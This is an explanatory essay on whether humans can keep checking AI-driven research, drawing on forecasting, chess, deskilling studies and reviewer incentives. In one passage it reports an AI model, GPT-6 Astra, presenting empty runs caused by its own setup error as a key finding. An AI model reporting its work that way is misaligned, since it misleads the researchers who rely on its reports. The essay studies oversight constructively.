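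One reason to keep someone in that position is that AI models may fail on events unlike those in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, retrained an AI weather model without any storms of Category 3 or above. It could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately unless it had been trained on such storms in a different ocean. This matters most for weather with no precedent anywhere in the record, where a forecaster can at least reason from physics or consult a physics-based model.

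As computers produced more of the numbers, the Weather Service moved its staff towards advising the people who use them. Forecasters once typed their forecasts as text. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) describes the digital database that replaced those texts and lets other software retrieve the forecast for any place. The change gave forecasters more time for what the agency calls decision support. For example, an emergency manager may have to decide by noon whether to order an evacuation, before anyone knows whether the storm will turn. The forecaster can explain how likely the worst case is, how much the models disagree and whether waiting three hours would make the storm's path clear.

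This advice is harder to score than a temperature forecast. If the town evacuates and the storm turns away, the advice may still have been good. So forecasters have moved from a task on which the computer could beat them every day to one that nobody scores daily. The lack of scores doesn't make the new task less useful, but the evidence of its value is much weaker than it was for the old task.

### When a second opinion improves a forecast

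Forecasters can be less accurate than a computer and still improve its forecast, if they make different mistakes. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to work out the best mixture. Let *h* be the typical size of the human's error, *m* the typical size of the machine's, and *r* the correlation between the two errors. The correlation is 1 if they always err together and 0 if one error gives no clue to the other. Errors on both sides average out to zero. If the human forecast gets weight *w* and the machine's gets 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the mixture is

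*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rhm*.

The value of *w* that makes this smallest is

*w* = (*m*² − *rhm*) / (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*).

The denominator is positive unless the two forecasts always make identical errors, so the human's weight is positive only if *m*² is greater than *rhm*, which means *r* must be less than *m*/*h*. A person who is as accurate as the machine gets a positive weight unless they make exactly the same errors. If a person's errors are ten times as large as the machine's, any correlation above 0.1 makes the person's weight negative.

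If a person's errors are twice the size of the machine's (*m* = 1, *h* = 2), the limit for *r* is 0.5.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the human | Typical error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | about 10% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the person's opinion reduces the typical error by only about 2%, and at 0.5 it doesn't reduce the error at all. At higher correlations, the formula gives the opinion a negative weight, so the best forecast would move slightly away from it.

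These gains also depend on giving the person's judgment the right weight. If the person at a correlation of 0.3 insists on equal weight, the typical error rises from 1 to about 1.24, even though their input could have helped a little at a lower weight. This is a common danger when people decide for themselves how much to defer.

In the 2003 weather data, human and machine errors were almost the same size, so the forecasters deserved some weight in a combined forecast at any correlation below about 0.97. But the gain would have been small. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, the best mixture would have had errors between 1 and 2% smaller than the MOS average alone.

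Forecasters who see MOS before making up their own minds probably make smaller errors, but their errors are also more like those of MOS. A weather service that wants an independent opinion would have to ask for it before showing the forecaster the MOS forecast, and accept that the opinion will be less accurate by itself.

The formula also gives a forecaster the same weight every day, though they might deserve none on a routine day and half when fog threatens an airport. Forecasters then have to recognise which kind of day it is, or their needless corrections on routine days will offset the skill they add on difficult ones.

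### How the window closed in chess

Chess engines overtook people while still making mistakes that a person could correct. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played one in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used engines.

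In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed Cramton and Stephen's success to a better process. They knew how to direct their engines and when to make them search deeper. This process suited the engines of the time, which calculated short sequences almost perfectly but misjudged some plans that took many moves to unfold. People were much weaker overall, but they made different errors from the engines, so *r* was low enough for them to help.

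Engines then improved faster than people could. The best now have ratings of around 3,600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the rating system's formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect about two points from 100 games. The comparison is rough because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but someone who overrules a top engine today will usually make the move worse. In terms of the rule, *m* became so small beside *h* that almost any overlap in errors was too much for human judgment to help.

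People still play correspondence chess with engines, which the main international federation permits, and have days to think about each move. They choose openings, compare engines and decide where to spend computing time. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so the results can't show whether players still add something that their opponents match or whether the engines play so well that there is nothing left to add.

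In another field that automated its own work, many of the people adapted but their occupation disappeared. "Computer" was once the job title of a person who calculated by hand, for example to predict the path of a shell. In 1945 the US Army chose six of its human computers to program ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. At what is now NASA's Langley Research Center, Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of human computers, learned Fortran and taught it to colleagues. As late as 1962 the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson to check by hand the electronic computer's figures for his orbital flight. Knowing how to break a problem into calculations remained valuable for programmers, but within a few years nobody was hiring people to do the calculations themselves.

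### Experiments with people and AI together

Weather and chess could be special cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

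The average covers two opposite patterns. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They suggest this is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

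Combinations lost performance on average when the task was to choose between given options, but tended to gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks is less certain.

In a later study of creation tasks, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product problems and found that one person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it. They did not test the AI alone, so the experiment can't show how much the person added. Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas did not improve their agents' alignment methods is more direct evidence of what people add, but it applies only to choosing methods, not to choosing problems.

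### Choosing the next step in an experiment

Much of a researcher's judgment goes into small decisions, such as which explanation to test first when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and selected 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course before it eventually recovered. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the model had suggested the better step.

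Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic describes this as an early signal of improving research judgment, but stresses that the comparison is not like-for-like because the company had picked moments when people chose badly. The November figure is therefore unimpressive, since the model won about half the time against choices already known to have gone wrong.

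Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives an estimate of how the model would do over a whole project, if every decision resembled one set or the other. If researchers go wrong at a quarter of their decisions, the model's suggestion would be better in 31% of cases (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about two-thirds of their decisions.

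The 31% of suggestions that were improvements would still be valuable to someone who could pick them out. Over 100 decisions, a researcher who asked the model every time would receive 31 improvements and 69 suggestions no better than their own idea. The researcher would do more harm than good by accepting every suggestion, but would miss 16 chances to avoid a detour by ignoring them all. As with Snellman's forecasters, the skill lies in knowing when to depart from the guidance.

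A Claude model acting as judge might favour suggestions from other Claude models, but the 20% result makes a strong bias unlikely, because the judge preferred the human so often. Hindsight is a bigger problem. The judge knew that the detours had failed and the strong moves had worked, which would push it against the human in the first set and towards the human in the second. The gap between 64% and 20% is therefore probably wider than the real difference in quality. Anthropic also compared proposals, not outcomes, so a suggestion could look better than a detour and still have failed.

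The sessions also came from people who were already working with Claude. If a researcher took a detour because Claude had suggested it, part of the error attributed to the researcher was Claude's. An experiment could settle more of this by asking the researcher and the model for separate answers before either saw the other's, then carrying out both. A laboratory that did this regularly would learn *h*, *m* and *r* for its own decisions, as weather services have for theirs.

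### Tests on whole pieces of work

A single next step is much smaller than a research project. Epoch AI has tested models on the tasks its own staff do. One researcher ran the first test, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and in February 2026 the models failed every task. In October the organisation ran a larger version with six models and 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

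Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They still count this as failure, because every piece of work from those models would have gone back for revision. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so the figure doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. For example, they could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

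Part of an expert's judgment is recognizing when a result comes from a flaw in the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher who saw so many answers missing would suspect the setup first. A reader of the final report would have seen a finding stated with confidence, and would have caught the error only by asking how the experiment had produced it.

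In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the employee standard. Newer models had arrived within weeks without changing this result, but a few weeks is too short to establish much of a trend.

Epoch AI's staff wrote the requirements for their own jobs, and its tasks differ from those at a laboratory that trains large models. The score may also understate how much work AI has taken over if Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks that AI can do. In October the organisation dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. If this continues, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI can't do, and the average may barely move while staff hand over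 more and more of their work, which would make the list of dropped tasks as informative as the score.

Other researchers have tested agents more fully on open-ended work. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the result, and the authors know the question unusually well, though they may favor their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such work remains hard for the best agents, but calls the findings tentative because they need more cases and newer models.

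### Whether models can learn research taste

In all the tests so far, people still have better research taste than models. How much that matters varies from test to test, and none of the results shows that the advantage will last.

One argument that experts' taste will remain useful is that it draws on things models don't learn from text. Ding and colleagues cite critics who point to the tacit knowledge scientists pick up in a laboratory and to biases in the problems agents choose. The critics also worry that training models to produce answers people like makes the models' ideas more alike. If a thousand agents share the same taste, running more of them won't produce unusual ideas. A researcher with different habits could then be useful even if most of their ideas were worse, for the same reason that a weaker forecaster can improve a combined forecast.

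Taste may also become more important as other work takes less effort. At Anthropic, people working with Claude have come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. When anyone can have an experiment done by the afternoon, choosing the wrong one wastes less labour than it used to, but it still uses computing power that another experiment needed. One employee described the human advantage as "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task".

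The opposing view is that models will acquire taste as they have acquired other skills. Anthropic points out that models were once bad at explaining jokes and working out what another person believes, but became good at both. This is a good reason not to declare any skill permanently human. It doesn't show that models will acquire taste, because people can write down thousands of explained jokes for a model to learn from but seldom record the research projects they decided against.

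How well a model can learn to make research decisions depends largely on feedback. Computers came to predict the weather well partly because each forecast could be checked within days, and chess engines could play millions of games to a result. Small training experiments also produce results fairly quickly, so laboratories could probably train models to make good decisions about them. A decision to spend two years on a line of research produces one result, late, and nobody learns what the alternative would have produced. That makes long-range taste as hard for a person to learn as for a model, and researchers who believe they have it may just be remembering their successes. Human taste may therefore be safe from competition where there is the least evidence that it works.

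Some of what researchers call taste involves choices about what people want rather than predictions. One such choice is how much delay to accept for a safer model, much as a town must decide how many needless evacuations to accept to avoid missing one disaster. More accurate forecasts can inform that choice but can't settle it. People could still hand it over by asking an agent for a recommendation and approving whatever it proposes.

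In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, argue that aiming for AI that improves itself without people is a mistake. They propose "co-improvement", in which laboratories deliberately build AI to do research with people, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors. Laboratories would write benchmarks for collaboration and train models on them, as they already do for coding. Each project should both improve the models and add to the researchers' understanding.

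Weston and Foerster claim that this would be both faster and safer than removing people. The claim about speed depends on people and AI being good at different things, which fits the evidence from 2026 but may not stay true. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. As that happens, people will contribute less to accuracy, as happened in chess, unless they improve quickly enough or keep making very different mistakes from AI's. A laboratory that cared only about speed would eventually do better without them.

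A person who takes part at each step has more opportunities to notice that the research is heading somewhere nobody wants, and to redirect it. This safety claim doesn't depend on people being better researchers, so it could justify keeping them involved even when they slow the work, provided they still understand it well enough to notice problems. Weston and Foerster argue for a position and don't report an experiment, but one of its predictions would be easy to test. After a year of working with such a system, researchers should be better at finding errors in its work than colleagues who delegated to an agent.

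## How experts lose the skills that checking needs

Researchers who delegate a project to an agent give up practice as well as work. The worry that this will leave people unable to check the result is older than modern AI. In the early 1980s computers were taking over the control of industrial plants, and operators who had once run a process by hand now watched it and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these operators would be least prepared when the plant most needed them:

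1. People lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long spell of only watching, the same person may overshoot and set it swinging.
2. Automation takes over routine operation, which is where operators got their practice.
3. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, including emergencies. By the time someone has to take over, the process is usually misbehaving and needs unusual actions.
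4. The job therefore demands the most skill from people who have had the least practice.

The second and third steps don't hold everywhere. Operators get plenty of practice if alarms go off all day, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. And if a computer can shut a plant down safely and cheaply, nobody has to stabilise it by hand. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the problems Bainbridge described.

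AI laboratories in 2026 still resemble the plant with frequent alarms, since OpenAI's staff often have to step in during their agents' longer tasks. But Anthropic's staff correct Claude less and less often, so they are getting less practice at correcting it.

Practice can't fully prepare a person to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to confirm that it is making them well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

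### Lost skills, missing skills and missing context

A reviewer who misses an error may have lost the skill to find it, may never have learned it, or may have the skill but know too little about the case. Bainbridge described all three problems in operators of automated processes. Employers at the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even skilled manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

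In an AI laboratory, an engineer who debugged training runs for years and then left them to agents may suffer from skill atrophy. A new hire who has always had an agent may never have learned to debug one. A third engineer may debug well but join an agent's project in its second week, without knowing what the agent has already tried. Practice can restore the first engineer's skill and the new hire needs training, but the third engineer mostly needs time to read. (People can also have both the skill and the context and still accept a wrong answer from a machine, which is automation bias.)

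### Pilots without their instruments

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of skill loss among experts. In it, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with and without various automatic systems.

The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Flying an arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions and the assigned altitude on 5 of 48. When the autopilot flew, there were no course deviations and one altitude deviation. The pilots did worse during an aborted landing, a busy phase of flight, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while steering by hand with the flight director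 on.

The thinking skills needed for manual flight had declined more. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each next step of the route. All the pilots had trained in the older method of navigating by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next.

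The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and made an altimeter lag. The pilots found it much easier to notice a problem than to work out what it was. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

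Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone's skills had declined. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because people keep these skills by following what the automation does, or because attentive people navigate better anyway, and 16 pilots are too few to tell. The distinction between kinds of skill still matters for AI research, because checking an agent's experiment relies almost entirely on the kind that fared worse: keeping track of steps, comparing sources and diagnosing odd results.

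### Doctors with the AI switched off

In medicine, researchers have measured doctors' performance before and after AI was introduced. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage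 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors' exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients in the two periods also differed, although the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if those high rates were partly due to luck.

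Two other results in the study make it less likely that lost skill alone explains the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change. And doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. A loss of unaided skill should mainly lower the rate without AI, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower both rates.

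Later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly different from the first after adjustment for differences between patients.

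Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors pay less attention on days without AI when they expect it back soon, and recover once it is removed permanently. This is plausible, but a Japanese study counts against it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors there worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, and their detection without it did not decline, though three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

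The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, the Polish one. Budzyń and two co-authors called that study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors permanently worse is therefore weak. A temporary lapse is more plausible, and it would still matter to a laboratory whose AI reviewer broke down for a day.

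### Programmers who learn with an assistant

It is easier to test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and Trio's concepts.

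According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was widest in debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

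| Way of using AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked AI a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
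| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows learned about as much as those without AI. But the developers chose how to work, so the scores may reflect differences between them rather than how they used AI. The 86% comes from two people, who may simply have been good programmers. The last row still matters because many developers now review code by asking an AI to find the errors. The developers in that row had the lowest scores and worked the slowest.

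A quiz taken minutes after a short exercise can't show what people will know a year later. The developers also used a chat assistant, so they had to put the code in place themselves, whereas an agent can do the whole job. If anything, working with agents is most like the fourth row.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors worked with AI for much longer and showed no such harm. Their AI drew a box around possible growths, but the doctors still steered the camera, judged what they saw and removed the growths. The developers with the lowest scores had handed over the part of the task that taught the skill. This evidence suggests that AI's effect on learning depends more on which part of the work people keep doing themselves than on whether they use AI.

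### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

These experiments took the amount of practice as given, but organisations decide how much practice to pay for. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model that decision. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. In the model, evidence about whether a piece of work contains the error comes from three sources, which add up:

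*E* = *b* + *K* + *G*

Here *b* is what an untrained person could tell, *K* is what trained skill adds, and *G* is what the automated checker adds. If reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound work, they catch a share Φ(√*E* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Gan and Gan set *b* at 0.25. Suppose reviewers have a skill of 1 and the organisation considers training them to 2. The training raises detection from 59% to 68% with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong one (*G* = 16). Training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for it. Gan and Gan simulate what organisations would choose over time, and what happens when the checker stops working after working well for a long time.

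| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would detect 12.6%, so reviewers at the organisation with the strong checker start out only a little better than novices. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every missed error, but still decide that practice isn't worth it. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, an organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so on average the managers are right to want the better tool. The danger is in the first periods of a breakdown, before retraining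 takes effect.

An organisation that wants protection in those periods must start with more skill than the minimum it needs. Suppose it needs a capacity of 1, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to help. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 while it waits. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1. In general, the starting capacity is the requirement divided by *q*^(*L* − 1), where *q* is the share of capacity that survives each period and *L* is the training lag. If training took eight periods, the organisation would have to start with about 2.1.

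These results come from a model, and Gan and Gan chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured how fast reviewers of AI research lose their skills or how long they take to regain them. The central result also depends on the assumption that a checker replaces human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and a better tool of that kind would be a reason to train people more.

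Some protections take fewer resources than a large reserve of experts. If reviewers at the organisation with the strong checker accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5%. A laboratory whose AI reviewer goes offline can often hold its changes until the service returns. Waiting doesn't help if the reviewer keeps running but researchers discover that it has been missing a whole class of errors. They then have to recheck past work as well as new work.

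### Skills that people can afford to lose

Hardly any programmer needs to read machine code today, and a laboratory that made everyone practise it would waste their time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about medicine in a letter on the Polish study. A doctor who trusts AI to spot growths can give more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. They call this "skill reallocation", and think it is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

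An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre asked why the loss of skill should matter if AI finds more cancer overall, and answered that a biased system without supervision could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. In Poland, examinations with AI found more than examinations without it in the same months, but not more than doctors had found before AI was introduced, so the premise that AI finds more holds only for the first comparison.

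One way to tell whether AI researchers need a skill for checking is to ask whether anyone would rely on it to catch an error that the tools miss. Recognising that test data has leaked into the training data is such a skill, because the leak causes no visible failure. Researchers don't need to remember a library's exact commands for checking, since a wrong command usually causes a visible failure and an AI can correct it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz for much the same reason.

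Writing code and debugging it are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The developers Shen and Tamkin studied got better at debugging by fixing their own broken code. A laboratory could reasonably decide that its staff no longer need to write code by hand, then discover years later that this was how they had been learning to debug.

### Practice as a requirement

In some professions, regulators set a minimum amount of practice rather than leaving it to employers. Gan and Gan describe the American rules. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator must also pass an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline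 pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

Some evidence supports counting recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But take-offs and landings give pilots little practice at diagnosing a faulty altimeter, and Casner and colleagues found that diagnosis was among the weaker skills. Pilots in their study who had practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

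Encouraging experts to practise without recording how often they do is an even weaker safeguard. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and could not easily determine how often they flew by hand.

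Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could borrow the main elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without AI, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls behind. For research, the test could use analyses that experts have already verified, some with planted errors such as leaked test data, an unsuitable statistical test or a wrong sign. The test would complement the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

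A laboratory might set aside one day a month for researchers to diagnose a failed training run from the raw logs, or to judge an experiment before reading the agent's account of it. The cases should be varied and unexpected. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but a trainer can teach general strategies for finding the cause by using faults the trainee hasn't seen before.

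Good tests take a lot of time. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give only a rough estimate of a person's ability, too rough to detect the decline over one period in their illustration. If each case took an hour, one test would take a researcher five working weeks. Laboratories would have to pool results across a team, and the pooled results could show whether the team was getting worse but not which members needed help.

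A day without AI also slows the work, so a laboratory racing its competitors has a reason to cancel it. A reactor operator's employer can't cancel the required shifts in the same way, because the operator would lose active status. No comparable licence exists for people who review AI research.

### Where new experts would come from

Practice rules preserve skills that people already have, but they do little for a junior researcher who joins a laboratory where agents already fix crashed runs, rerun published experiments and write evaluation code. Beginners used to learn what a suspicious result looks like by doing those tasks. A laboratory that hires juniors only for their output will hire fewer once agents do the same work for less, and the lack of trained successors will become a problem only when its senior staff leave. If 10% of its expert reviewers left each year and nobody replaced them,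 fewer than half would remain after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

Experienced judges are hard to add quickly. Gan and Gan examined the records of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60%, and the number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide on papers, rose by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers, up from fewer than 12.

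It is uncertain whether AI is already changing how future experts learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill formation, found that newer cohorts practise in a different style from older ones, and that neither their skill level nor established users' adoption of AI explains the difference. Its tests do not show that AI caused the difference.

Beginners may not have to learn through production work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. AI laboratories have plenty of material for such exercises because agents log their failures in detail. A trainer can give a beginner the log of a real failure whose cause is known. But exercises may cover a narrower range than real work, and someone with experience has to choose them and explain what the beginner missed.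 In a letter, two doctors, Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommend that trainees have regular sessions with the AI switched off, combined with structured assessments.

Laboratories could test whether exercises are enough to teach juniors to check research, or whether they need to do real research themselves. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it. Some teams would also be randomly assigned extra training. If juniors on those teams found planted errors as well as earlier cohorts had, exercises could replace the research that juniors no longer do. If they didn't, laboratories would have to leave some real research to beginners, even where an agent could do it faster.

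## Approval without understanding

A reviewer can have the skill to find an error and the authority to stop it, and still approve the work without understanding it. This can happen even if everyone follows the rules, when there is a lot of work to review, the machine is usually right, and objecting has a downside for the reviewer but approving has none.

Suppose that one in 100 AI-written changes has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who spends half an hour on each change catches half of the flaws. On average, the reviewer has to read 200 changes, which takes 100 hours, to catch one flaw. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time and can spend those hours on their own research. If the AI improves until only one change in 1,000 is flawed, catching one flaw takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That may still be worth it to the laboratory, since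 one flaw can spoil a model, but the reviewer gets almost none of the benefit.

Reviewers have an incentive to approve changes. An objection delays a colleague, requires a written reason and makes the reviewer look foolish if the change turns out to be fine. A mistaken approval may come to light only months later, if at all, after several other people have also signed. The weather forecasters Snellman described had similar incentives, and many stopped departing from the computer's guidance.

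### Automation bias and accountability

Automation bias leads to what psychologists call errors of commission and omission. A researcher might accept an agent's wrong explanation of a crash even though it doesn't match the logs (commission), or overlook leaked test data because the automated reviewer didn't flag it (omission).

In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They explained it mainly by attention, since people with several things to do attend less to the one that a machine seems to be handling well. This is often a sensible way to divide one's time, which helps explain why the bias is hard to train away.

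OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, so they have to divide their attention among the agents. But most of the experiments in the 2010 review involved simulated flying or process control, so they can't show how large the effect is in research.

Holding people accountable for their decisions seems an obvious remedy for approval without understanding. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published two experiments, one with students and one with airline pilots, in which participants used automated aids in simulated flight tasks. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

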